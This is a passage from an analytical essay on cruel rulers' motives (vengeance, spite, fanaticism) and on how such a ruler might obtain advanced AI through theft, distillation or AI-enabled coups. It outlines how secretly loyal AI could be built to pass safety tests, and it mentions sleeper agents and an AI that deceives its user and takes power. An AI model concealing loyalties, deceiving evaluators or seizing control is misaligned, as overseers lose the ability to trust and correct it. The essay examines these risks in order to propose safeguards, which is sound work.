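A test for sadism would miss a ruler who takes no pleasure in pain but thinks his enemies should suffer. He may want to avenge a brother or believe he is doing justice, and he might look away while others carry out his orders. The argument about punishment simulations therefore doesn't depend on the ruler being a sadist, if some other motive can make him want suffering for its own sake.

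### Four kinds of hostility

Vengefulness is a lasting wish to make someone suffer for a real or imagined wrong to oneself or one's group. Retributivism is less personal, because it applies whoever the victims were, and a retributivist may feel calm about it. Spite is a willingness to accept a loss just to make someone else worse off, even when there is no wrong to avenge. Fanatical hatred is hatred of a whole group that an ideology labels as evil, including members who have never harmed anyone.

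| Motive | What sets it off | Who is the target | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vengefulness | A wrong to oneself or one's group | The wrongdoer, or people who stand for the wrongdoer | Seeing the wrongdoer suffer and understand why |
| Spite | Someone else's success or advantage | A rival, guilty or not | Leaving the rival worse off |
| Retributivism | A wrong to anyone | The guilty | The amount of suffering the guilty deserve |
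| Fanatical hatred | A belief that a group is evil | Everyone in the group | Perhaps only the group's destruction or endless punishment |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. In 1918, after assassins had killed two Bolshevik officials and an attacker had wounded Lenin, the Bolshevik newspaper *Krasnaya Gazeta* printed a call for revenge, which *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes. Like vengeance, it was a response to a wrong against the group. But the writer targeted a whole social class, calling for "floods of the blood of the bourgeois" and "as much as possible" of it. The passage is close to fanatical hatred because no particular number of deaths would have satisfied this demand.

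Robespierre, who dominated the French revolutionary government during its Terror, sounds more like a retributivist. "To punish the oppressors of humanity is clemency; to forgive them is cruelty," he said in 1794. He may have meant that oppressors deserve punishment, but he may also have meant that sparing them is cruel to the people they will go on to oppress. A ruler who cared only about protecting those people would have no reason to punish a prisoner who exists only inside a sealed computer, because such a prisoner poses almost no threat.

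The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China is a better example of fanatical hatred. The followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war against "demons", and more than twenty million people died. An apology or amends cannot end hatred of an enemy seen as a demon. But the rebels' declared aim was to rid the world of demons, not to keep them alive to suffer.

It is hard to show that a ruler acted out of spite. Saddam Hussein may have done so in early 1991, when Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait set fire to hundreds of oil wells that he was about to lose anyway. But the smoke also hampered air attacks, and Saddam had accused Kuwait of stealing Iraqi oil, so his motive may have been military advantage or revenge. In any case, spite is a weak motive for building a punishment simulation, because a defeated rival is already worse off.

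A vengeful ruler may have more use for a simulated prisoner than for a corpse or an effigy, because a simulated prisoner could understand the punishment. Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues (2022) compared messages that victims might receive after an offence. Messages that restored the victim's sense of power helped, but messages in which the offender showed a moral change of heart helped more. If rulers are like these victims, a vengeful ruler would want the prisoner to understand the punishment, and might stop once the prisoner did.

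### Who becomes vengeful with power

A vengeful person can do little harm without power, so it matters whether gaining power makes people more vengeful. Strelan, Weick and Vasiljevic (2014) found in *Power and Revenge* that the effect depends on how powerful people felt before gaining it.

In three of their four experiments, they measured how much power people felt they had in everyday life, using statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say". In the other, they measured how dominant people were. In all four, they gave some participants a brief feeling of power, asked everyone to imagine that somebody had wronged them, and recorded how much each person wanted revenge.

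| Participants | How they induced a feeling of power | What the comparison group did | Link between everyday powerlessness and revenge among those made to feel powerful (0 = none) | How often chance alone would give a link this strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 students in Australia | Writing about a time they had power | Wrote about a time they lacked it | 0.37 | 4.6% |
| 42 students in the UK | Writing about a time they had power | Wrote about an ordinary day | 0.43 | 4.7% |
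| 85 students in the UK | Standing upright in an open posture for two minutes | Sat hunched on a box | 0.32 | 3.9% |
| 294 people online, mostly students | Making a fist | Held out an open palm | 0.23 | 1.0% |

Among people who had just felt powerful, those who usually felt powerless or scored low on dominance wanted more revenge. The comparison groups showed no reliable link between these traits and a desire for revenge. When Strelan and colleagues pooled the results, they found that feeling powerful made habitually powerless people more vengeful and habitually powerful people less so, but made no difference on average. They suggest that people who often feel powerless see an offence as a greater threat and have learned to associate power with revenge, while secure people can let the offence go.

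The fourth experiment also found that participants wanted revenge far more than they intended to take it. Men and women wanted it equally, but men were more willing to act. A ruler with an obedient AI would face fewer obstacles to acting on that desire than these participants did, since giving the order would take almost no effort.

These experiments are weak evidence about dictators. Nobody in them had real power, and the wrongs were imaginary and mostly ordinary, such as a friend forgetting to post a job application. Three of the four results only just pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, whereas a solid effect would normally produce some clearer results. Other researchers have failed to reproduce several of the best-known effects of power postures, although people tend to report feeling more powerful in them.

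If the finding does hold for rulers, those who felt humiliated for years and then gained power suddenly are the most worrying. A dictator whom everyone has obeyed for three decades should be less vengeful, unless he still feels weak. A person who seized control through AI might never have had to build a following, and so might be closer to the humiliated newcomer, but that is speculation.

### Vengeful citizens and war

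A leader can also use other people's wish for revenge. The political scientist Rachel Stein argues that leaders of democracies with vengeful populations can use carefully chosen rhetoric to turn that vengefulness into support for war. To test this, she measured each democracy's vengefulness by how long it had kept the death penalty. Democracies that had kept it longer were significantly more likely to start conflicts.

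Opinion data on individual Americans fit her argument. Supporters of the death penalty were clearly more hawkish than its opponents about the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, even after accounting for ideology.

The death penalty is a crude measure of vengefulness, since a country may keep it because people think it deters murder. The United States has both kept it and fought many wars, so it could strongly affect any correlation between the two. Even if Stein is right, her theory explains how leaders win support from vengeful citizens, but not what the leaders themselves want. A dictator whose AI did the work of soldiers and officials wouldn't need that support, though a punishment the public approved of would meet less resistance.

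### What makes a fanatic

Vengefulness usually starts from something that happened to a particular person, whereas fanaticism can spread to millions of people who have no grievance of their own. Althaus and colleagues call the three characteristics in their definition of fanaticism the "fanatical triad".

Fanatics are absolutely certain about both facts and morals because they rely on an authority they believe cannot be wrong, such as a holy book, a party or a leader. Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess declared that the Führer was always right, and the Khmer Rouge had a slogan that the organisation could not make mistakes. Fanatics therefore see anyone who doubts the authority as both mistaken and wicked.

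Dividing people into good and evil camps has been called Manichean tribalism, after an ancient religion that saw the world as a struggle between light and darkness. Fanatics blame the enemy for nearly every problem and see compromise as betrayal.

If fanatics believe that victory will bring paradise or a perfect society, almost any violence in pursuit of it can seem justified to them. Some go further and treat compassion as a weakness.

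People can have each characteristic to varying degrees, and the most dangerous fanatics are high on all three. Althaus and colleagues imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs only as probabilities and so might change his mind. They also distinguish fanaticism from strong moral conviction. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he listened to evidence, worked with people on the other side of the racial divide and rejected violence.

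They distinguish fanatics, many of whom are willing to die for their cause, from people with dark personality traits, who are mostly selfish. But they also say that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong dark traits. So when such a leader does something cruel, it is often impossible to tell whether it came from his beliefs or his character.

### Fanaticism and the worst atrocities

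Althaus and colleagues support their concern with a count of 116 events since 1800 in which deliberate mass violence killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten deadliest account for 181 million deaths, or 68%. They judge fanaticism a major driver of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion and the regimes of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The two exceptions are King Leopold II's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states.

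They also classified the perpetrators in events with more than 500,000 deaths. These events killed about 253 million people:

| Who was responsible | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Neither category | About 39 million | About 15% |

Totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60% of the deaths and democracies for less than 3%.

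These figures depend on many judgements. Althaus and colleagues counted an event as fanatical if it involved totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism, and if that ideology seemed to be one of the few most important causes. They split the Second World War into three entries. They included the famine of the early 1930s in Ukraine because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. They excluded the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, because they think he did not intend it. For three nineteenth-century cases, they also counted deaths from disease and hunger because the records are too poor to separate these from other deaths. They say that they are not historians and are unsure of many classifications.

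The main result holds under some of the obvious changes. Adjusting for world population, for example, would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven. The 69% is the share of deaths caused by fanatical actors, which is probably larger than the share caused by fanaticism, because fanatical governments also fight for territory and kill people who threaten their power.

Other scholars also find that ideology matters but describe its role differently. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, analysed data from 1800 to 2020 and found that all three were associated with atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. In his model, the basic motive is to acquire territory, and group identity adds to it. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, connects ideology with radicalised ideas about security.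 On this view, perpetrators may kill mainly because they see the victims as a threat. He estimates that mass killings have caused between 80 and 200 million deaths since 1900, a range wide enough that exact percentages call for caution.

### Famines, liberal states and conquerors

The most common complaint about the count is that it leaves out deaths from policy failures. If these were included, the famines in British India, which killed around 25 to 30 million people, would rank among the worst disasters of the period. Critics have also called the method circular, because selecting cases of deliberate killing makes it likely to turn up fanatics.

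The authors reply that people also kill deliberately for land, money or personal glory, so the result was not inevitable. They accept that including famines would add British famines and a Chinese famine of 1907, but it would also add the Great Leap Forward, which they regard as fanatical even though Mao did not intend the deaths. They leave out accidents mainly because deliberate harm reveals more about values. That is a good reason for their purpose, but leaving out accidents makes the count a poor guide to which governments have caused the most deaths.

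A second complaint is that the count is too favorable to liberal states. In 1965 and 1966, an anti-communist purge in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people. Western powers encouraged the purge and supplied intelligence. An Indonesian reader of the essay argued that dangerous ideologies can also be confident, respectable and apparently rational. The authors agreed that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but they attributed the killings largely to fanatical anti-communism and said that liberal states violate their own principles when they commit such crimes. Another reader pointed out that communists similarly say Stalin's crimes violated communist principles.

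The authors' partial answer is that liberal principles include courts, elections and a free press, which can expose and correct abuses, whereas Leninist parties set out to concentrate power. But if violence backed by a liberal state counts as fanatical whenever it is bad enough, the category becomes rather elastic, and evidence against the theory is harder to find.

Another reader raised the Mongols, who killed enormous numbers of people but, in this reader's view, wanted an empire and did not think of their victims as evil. Althaus and colleagues suggest that religion may have partly driven Genghis Khan's ambitions, but their better reply is that a pure conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever. For punishment simulations, this matters more than the death toll, because a conqueror stops caring about his enemies once they are out of the way.

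The same point weakens the atrocity count as evidence for the wider argument, because the count measures deaths, and the dead no longer suffer. Althaus and colleagues chose deaths because they are easier to count, and they accept that torture is probably the more relevant harm. Many of the deaths attributed to fanatics occurred under Stalin's regime, yet his papers give little sign that he wanted his victims' pain to last. The count is good evidence that fanatics will kill on a huge scale, but it doesn't show how many of them would rather keep their victims alive to suffer.

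### Who is guilty, and how much they deserve

Althaus and colleagues argue that fanaticism removes the usual limits on how many people someone believes deserve punishment, and how much they deserve. If they are right, fanatics would be more likely to want living victims.

Fanatics consider more people guilty because they do not require a serious crime. Disagreeing with part of the ideology may be enough. Stalin had fellow communists shot as Trotskyists, and the jihadist group Islamic State murdered other Muslims for being insufficiently devout. A fanatic who is absolutely certain also has no reason to worry about convicting the innocent.

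The punishment grows because the punishers believe their enemy is irredeemable. Ordinary punishment can end when the offender has served the sentence or has changed. If the punishers see the enemy as evil by nature, neither can happen, so the punishment has no obvious end. Islamic State fighters burned captives alive and proudly distributed the films.

Increases in the number of victims and the length of their punishment multiply each other. A ruler who imprisons 1,000 people for 20 years each inflicts 20,000 years of punishment. If he punished a million people for 1,000 years each, the total would be a billion years, or 50,000 times as much. No ruler could keep human bodies alive that long, but one who could run digital minds might not face the same limit.

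### Religious and secular punishment

A religious fanatic already has a model of unlimited punishment. Some Christian and Islamic traditions hold that hell is real and that its torments are endless and worse than any earthly pain. In the Quran, God replaces the skin of the damned when it has burned, so that they keep feeling the fire. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked". He added that God's justice and their own escape please them directly, while the pain itself pleases them only indirectly. This distinction is close to the one between retributivism and sadism.

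Many believers reject this picture of hell. Some Christians expect God to save everyone eventually, and others think the damned cease to exist. Sufism, an old tradition within Islam, emphasises divine mercy. In Buddhism and Hinduism, people leave hell once they have worked off their bad karma.

Mainstream theology contains a strong objection to building a hell, even for believers who accept eternal torment. Christianity and Islam both teach that God created hell and that judgement belongs to God alone. A ruler who made his own hell would usurp God's place, which most believers would recognise as blasphemy.

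Someone would therefore have to misread the religion, or use it to excuse cruelty. Althaus and colleagues think this could happen because some believers feel a duty to make prophecies come true. Islamic State spent resources defending Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because of a prophecy about a final battle there. A ruler with the same attitude might decide that God wanted him to create the hell that scripture describes. Althaus and colleagues also imagine an AI so sycophantic that it builds heaven and hell without being told to, because a believer expects them to exist.

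However, defending a town is very different from building a hell. Soldiers have fought over holy places for thousands of years, and a prophesied battle needs people to fight it, but scripture contains no instruction to build the afterlife.

A secular fanatic has no doctrine of hell to copy, but he also doesn't believe that judgement belongs to God, so he could punish "traitors" or "counter-revolutionaries" for as long as he thought they deserved it. The wish for extreme punishment doesn't depend on religion. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive, paralysed and in agony. He insists that he would never want to act on it, even though he had far better reasons to hate Hitler than most fanatics have to hate their enemies.

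If retribution can come from belief as well as from cruelty, both sadists and fanatics should be more willing than other people to create a hell. The survey by Althaus and colleagues gives this some support. Wanting to create a hell correlated with sadism at 0.25. They had chosen a sadism questionnaire with no items about people deserving to suffer, so overlapping questions don't explain the correlation. The correlations with several statements meant to measure fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was for the view that society should always uphold the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree.

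These links are modest. Even a correlation of 0.37 means that one answer accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. Part of the pattern could also arise because some people tend to agree with any survey statement. And the figures for fanaticism are too close to the one for sadism to show that fanatical belief is more dangerous than sadism.

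## How a cruel ruler could come to control advanced AI

A ruler who wanted a punishment simulation would need AI that follows orders and can do the work of engineers, guards and probably soldiers. Someone who already rules a country could build, buy, copy or steal this AI, or someone could take power in a country that already has the best AI. A poor dictatorship lacks money, chips and scientists, while a usurper in a rich country would have all three and would mainly have to overcome resistance from other people.

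### Building it at home

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* names Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the three clearly fanatical regimes. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Liberal democracies produce roughly 75% of that output, and the leading AI companies are mostly American.

The most advanced AI is very expensive. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Data centres could cost hundreds of billions. North Korea's economy produces about $30 billion a year, so a $100 billion data centre would cost more than three years of the country's entire output.

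A dogmatic regime tends to be bad at science because it punishes doubt. Althaus and colleagues think Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Scientists who fled the Nazis then helped to defeat them. A fanatical ruler might also cripple his AI by making it agree with scripture or party doctrine, while his rivals let theirs follow the evidence.

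But fanatical regimes have got round this before by exempting the fields they needed from doctrine. Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons. An AI might similarly learn to repeat doctrine to its owner while reasoning normally about engineering. This obstacle also does little to stop a ruler who is sadistic but not fanatical, because he has no doctrine to get in the way.

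A weak country could look for allies, but fanatics are bad at forming coalitions. Communists, religious fundamentalists and ethnic nationalists tend to see one another as enemies, and all of them distrust moderates. They do cooperate when it suits them, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years. Today Iran and North Korea are loosely aligned with Russia and China, and of the four, only China has AI close to the best.

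Althaus and colleagues describe China's government as authoritarian but pragmatic, and far from truly fanatical. But governments change, and an autocrat who wanted total control over a country like China would find much of what they needed already in place. A cruel person who rose to the top there would also start with much more than 0.5% of world output.

### Downloading, copying and stealing models

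A regime that can't build a leading AI model may still be able to get one. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model in private and retrain it. A dictator's engineers could therefore retrain the model so that it no longer refuses their requests.

These open-weight models are not far behind the best. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index as of 3 December 2026:

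| Model | Score | How long before that date a closed public model had reached the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed, from the US company Anthropic) | 368 | It was the leader |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model, Chinese) | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (best US open-weight model) | 323 | 177 days |

Other measurements are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking skills.

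Any government with the hardware can get, for free, models roughly as capable as those paying customers elsewhere had in early September. It would still be behind the leading labs, which, as Raschka points out, may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Running a model in enormous numbers also takes chips and electricity that poor countries don't have. And the three-month gap may come to matter more. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, progress could become so fast that a few months' lead would be enormous.

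Developers can also copy a closed model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training their own model on a large number of the closed model's answers. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused China-based companies of doing this systematically, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The agencies named six companies and said the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation helps developers stay close behind the leader, but they still need their own engineers and computers to train the copy.

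Stealing the weights would close the gap at once. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects them. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. A lab at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The ratings come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. If they are right, the weights may be safe mainly because no determined state has yet tried hard enough to steal them.

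AI companies are trying to improve their security by hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility instead of leaving it to private businesses.

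A thief would get only the version of the model that existed at the time of the theft. If the model still needed human experts to improve it, a country without them would soon fall behind again. If the model could do AI research on its own, the thief might keep up for as long as the hardware allowed. Theft therefore becomes more dangerous as models improve, and a country's lack of scientists becomes less of an obstacle.

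### What North Korea's thefts show

Of the three fanatical regimes, North Korea has the best-documented record of large-scale theft by hacking. In late October 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The FBI had already blamed the group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Analysts attribute more than $13 billion in losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hackers, and the average loss per attack has risen from $50 million to $185 million.

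Binance first traced the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop, then found other points of entry. The attackers' software erased traces of itself as it went. The same skills could help attackers break into an AI lab, where employees' computers are also an obvious way in.

The weights of a leading AI model are harder to steal and use than cryptocurrency. A thief needs only a short secret key to take control of cryptocurrency, but stealing the weights means copying out very large files unnoticed. A government also needs the machines to run the model, whereas any government can use stolen money immediately.

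North Korea's thefts could help it pay for computers for AI. The amount stolen from Binance equals about a fifth of the country's annual output. Security firms said about $3 billion of it had been frozen within days, and one researcher says the hacking group quickly sells stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The money left after that might cover a large training run, but not a data centre costing hundreds of billions of dollars. A former FBI official says the regime spends stolen money on its weapons programme, so it would have to divert some of that money to AI.

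North Korea could plausibly steal a good model, but much less plausibly run millions of copies of it. If the technology to simulate people existed, the regime could perhaps punish a few of them, but not on the scale of a suffering risk unless computing became vastly cheaper.

### Rulers need people who can refuse

Taking power where AI is most advanced would avoid these shortages, but until now taking power has required many people to cooperate. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, leak or work slowly. The Nazi leadership seems to have stopped arresting the July plotters' relatives partly because well-connected Germans objected.

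Davidson describes two kinds of coup in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a sitting leader gradually gets rid of the courts, legislators and other checks on his power.

Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another, so they want to be on the winning side. According to Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson draws on, plotters mainly need to convince every unit that the others have already accepted the coup. They capture a radio station, announce that they have won and occupy important buildings. If nobody publicly objects, the units go along and the coup succeeds. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army might be enough, even if most of the rest would prefer the old government, because soldiers who dislike the coup don't know how many others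 agree with them.

Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

Plotters also have to govern after a coup. Davidson mentions one in Ghana whose leaders eventually returned power to a more democratic government, because so many people were dissatisfied and the country could not function well without them.

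Sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in both seizing power and keeping it. Robots could replace the soldiers who carry out a coup, and AI workers could replace anyone who went on strike against it. The new ruler could then replace his own allies. In a prison run by AI, there would be no human guards to object to an order to torture.

Forethought's April 2025 report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can operate robots well enough to replace soldiers. Forethought described this as far beyond the AI of the time. It acknowledged broad disagreement about whether and when such AI would arrive, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

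### AI loyal to one leader

The simplest way to stage an AI-enabled coup would be to have the state's AI openly obey one person. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, since many people would insist that AI in the army or the civil service follow the law. But the head of state has legitimate authority over both and strong reasons to want obedient staff.

In one of its scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state argues that, as commander-in-chief, he should be able to command them. Their makers are in a hurry and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. He later gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

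In another scenario, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI that puts the president's orders first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it.

A president would not need a brilliant strategy to take over with a robot army, Davidson told AXRP. Armed drones have never checked whether orders are legal, and a president could insist that military robots don't either. Davidson thinks a personal robot army would clearly violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that its text forbids one. The takeover might not look much like a coup. The president would ignore one court ruling after another and use drones to disperse protesters.

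A coup using automated forces best suits a cruel leader who is already in office. It depends on armies replacing many of their soldiers with machines, and armies still consist mostly of people. But competition between countries pushes them to automate, and a coup would not require a fully automated army.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users but is really working for someone else. Forethought thinks the likeliest person to arrange this is a senior executive at a leading AI company. The process would go roughly as follows:

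1. The company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that obey its chief executive.
2. The chief executive tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor and helps it pass safety tests.
4. The army buys AI from the company, or uses the company's AI to design weapons.
5. The chief executive gives the order, and the weapons obey him.

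If one system in ten were loyal to him and the others did nothing in a crisis, Davidson thinks that could be enough.

Companies have rarely overthrown governments. The best-known cases involve rich American firms operating in poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a military coup to protect its business. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to seize power. He suggests this is because weapons have needed soldiers to operate them, and armies buy from several companies, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a single dominant AI developer would remove the second.

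Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. But in 2025 this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover, and it took so much technical work that nobody could easily have added it to a prominent model without colleagues noticing. The danger increases once AI does that work in place of the colleagues who might have noticed.

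An AI that can hide its loyalties from an army might also hide them from the man using it to plot a coup. If he were wrong about whom it served, he might win the coup and then lose power to the AI, along with the chance to carry out his plans for his enemies.

### Exclusive access and Claude Mythos

A small group could also gain a decisive advantage by having sole access to the strongest AI. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, especially if AI speeds up its own development or a government merges the companies into one national project. Fewer people within each developer could have full access too, as staff lose it on security grounds. But a chief executive or head of state could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use. A chief executive also has considerable influence over how the company uses its computers.

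So far, rival developers have kept any lead short. When open-weight models are three or four months behind, a group relying on better AI would have to act quickly, and its opponents would also have fairly good AI. But this comparison covers only released models.

Exclusive access to advanced AI can arise for good reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous for public release because it could find and exploit software weaknesses without human help. Its defensive programme, Project Glasswing, instead gave access to a small set of customers and selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their own systems.

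One view among writers on AI governance is that the Mythos model made some kinds of coup easier by reducing the number of people needed. A few plotters with such a model could disrupt communications or government systems at a critical moment, which once took a large team of experts. On this view, Glasswing is a good precedent because defenders got the model before attackers did.

The other concern was that Anthropic, a private company, had decided on its own which institutions deserved protection and whom to trust with the tool. It may have chosen well, but it had no law or agreed standard to follow. Someone planning a coup would have a reason to infiltrate, pressure or win over whoever makes such decisions.

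Mythos supports part of Forethought's argument by showing that a company can have a capability with military value and keep it from nearly everyone, but it doesn't show that such a capability is enough to take over a country. Hacking could paralyse an army that relies on computers, but the plotters would still need a force of their own, unless the army had autonomous weapons they could capture. The advantage may also be brief. If open-weight models lagged behind Mythos in hacking by the usual amount of time, they would match it by about the end of 2026, and both plotters and defenders would have them.

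### Safeguards and their limits

Forethought describes several ways to turn control of AI into control of armed force, and proposes rules against each:

| Path to a coup | How the plotter gets armed force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI puts one leader's orders above the law | Nobody can command enough AI systems alone to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Weapons obey the person who secretly controls their AI | The army uses several independent AI developers |
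| Hacking | Plotters with much better AI disable some weapons and capture others | Defenders get the best hacking AI first and use it to fix weaknesses |
| Secret build-up | Automated factories produce an army of drones before anyone notices | Governments closely supervise AI weapons research and factories that could make arms |

For all of these, developers would train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. But the law may be unclear. In a constitutional crisis, authorities disagree about what is legal, and a leader with a good AI adviser could invent a convincing justification.

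Training a model to behave well doesn't rule out a secret loyalty, because a secretly loyal model would behave well during tests. Forethought therefore recommends audits, in which independent investigators examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Companies could make secret changes harder by splitting development between teams and having several people review all the code. They could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and check later that nobody has altered it.

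An audit may fail if the auditors have much weaker AI than the company they are investigating. If only one developer is at the frontier, its own AI may be the only system good enough to do the audit, and that AI might share the secret loyalty. Having rival developers helps, since each can use its AI to check the others.

Many of these measures would have to bind the people who run the companies and the government, who could try to remove them. Forethought argues that some would be hard for any one party to remove alone. For example, a government can't unilaterally rewrite a supplier's terms of service, and legislators from other parties would resist losing oversight. Forethought also expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. That seems right for an ambitious executive, but less so for a fanatic who believes that victory will bring paradise.

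Limiting the number of people with access to a model makes it harder for North Korea to steal but easier for an insider to monopolise. A single government project might guard its weights better than several companies would, but it would leave a president with only one organisation to capture. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with a limited number of independent bodies, such as auditors and legislators from all major parties, and avoiding a single project unless other risks make it necessary.

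### Are people who attempt coups crueller?

An AI-enabled coup would lead to a punishment simulation only if the person who seized power wanted one. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that someone willing to take over is probably less moral than average and more likely to have dark traits. It adds that humans may be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for AI.

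This argument is reasonable, but it is not based on measurements of people who have attempted coups. It has some historical support. Althaus and colleagues note that most ideological fanatics who have gained power, including Lenin and Mao, did so through violent coups or revolutions, where certainty and readiness to use terror help.

AI could weaken this selection. A coup that depended on deception and obedient machines would require less killing and less skill at dominating other people. It would tempt people who would never have led a revolution, including technically minded ones who believed they were preventing something worse. Althaus and colleagues think that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. They worry more about how much worse the results of a coup by such people would be.

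Even if sadists are much more likely than other people to seize power, they may still be a small minority of those who do. Suppose that one person in 200 is as sadistic as historians judged Hitler to be, and that such people are five times as likely as anyone else to seize power. They would then make up about one in 40 usurpers, or about one in 11 if they were 20 times as likely. These multipliers are invented, and nobody has good figures to replace them. The calculation also leaves out fanatics, vengeful people and those who become cruel once nobody can stop them.

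Seizing power more plausibly selects for ruthlessness than for sadism. A usurper has to be willing to harm people who are in the way but doesn't have to enjoy it, and the two traits are only modestly related. The typical leader of an AI-enabled coup might therefore kill opponents without hesitation and then forget about them.

### Secure within their own borders

A cruel ruler could build a punishment simulation without conquering the world. He would need only a territory with enough computers, and neighbours who could not or would not interfere.

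Forethought thinks that a coup in the leading AI country could eventually give its leaders control of everyone else. Althaus and colleagues consider it more likely that several powers will remain. The world has nearly always had more than one power, and even after the Cold War, when the United States was by far the strongest, it did not control North Korea or Iran. Several American companies and China are also developing AI. Althaus and colleagues cite a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website, that gives a 74% chance that several powers will share control of transformative AI.

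Some of those powers might have terrible rulers and still last. North Korea's regime has survived since 1948 and Iran's since 1979, for most of that time without advanced AI. AI could make surveillance and censorship far more thorough. It could also replace soldiers who might mutiny, and mutiny has often been the best hope of removing a dictator from within.

Foreign governments might be unable to help a cruel ruler's victims. North Korea can abuse its people partly because it could do terrible damage to any invader. If future weapons favour defenders in the same way, a small state could hold off a much stronger one. Distance might have a similar effect if people settled in space.

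Governments that could intervene may also choose not to. Many people object to meddling in other countries, with good reason, given the history of colonialism. Governments also put up with cruel regimes that are useful to them. The Western democracies fought alongside Stalin, and during the Cold War the United States supported coups in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Victims inside a computer would be easier to ignore than refugees, because they could not escape and people outside might not know they existed.

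The size of a ruler's territory would limit how much suffering they could cause. Today, a regime that produced 0.5% of world output could afford only a small share of the world's computers. Althaus and colleagues consider a much later period, when civilisations might spread through space and a ruler with 1% of the accessible universe would have far more resources than all of humanity has now. The regime would have to survive an enormous technological change without reforming or losing to a rival. No fanatical state has lasted a century in the modern world, though none has had AI that could replace everyone who might turn against it.

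## From grievance to simulation

A cruel ruler with obedient AI and secure borders could torture living prisoners without simulating anyone. To build a punishment simulation, the ruler would have to want simulated people to suffer too. That would depend on what the ruler hopes to get from the punishment and on how good a copy of a person engineers can make.

### Four kinds of victim

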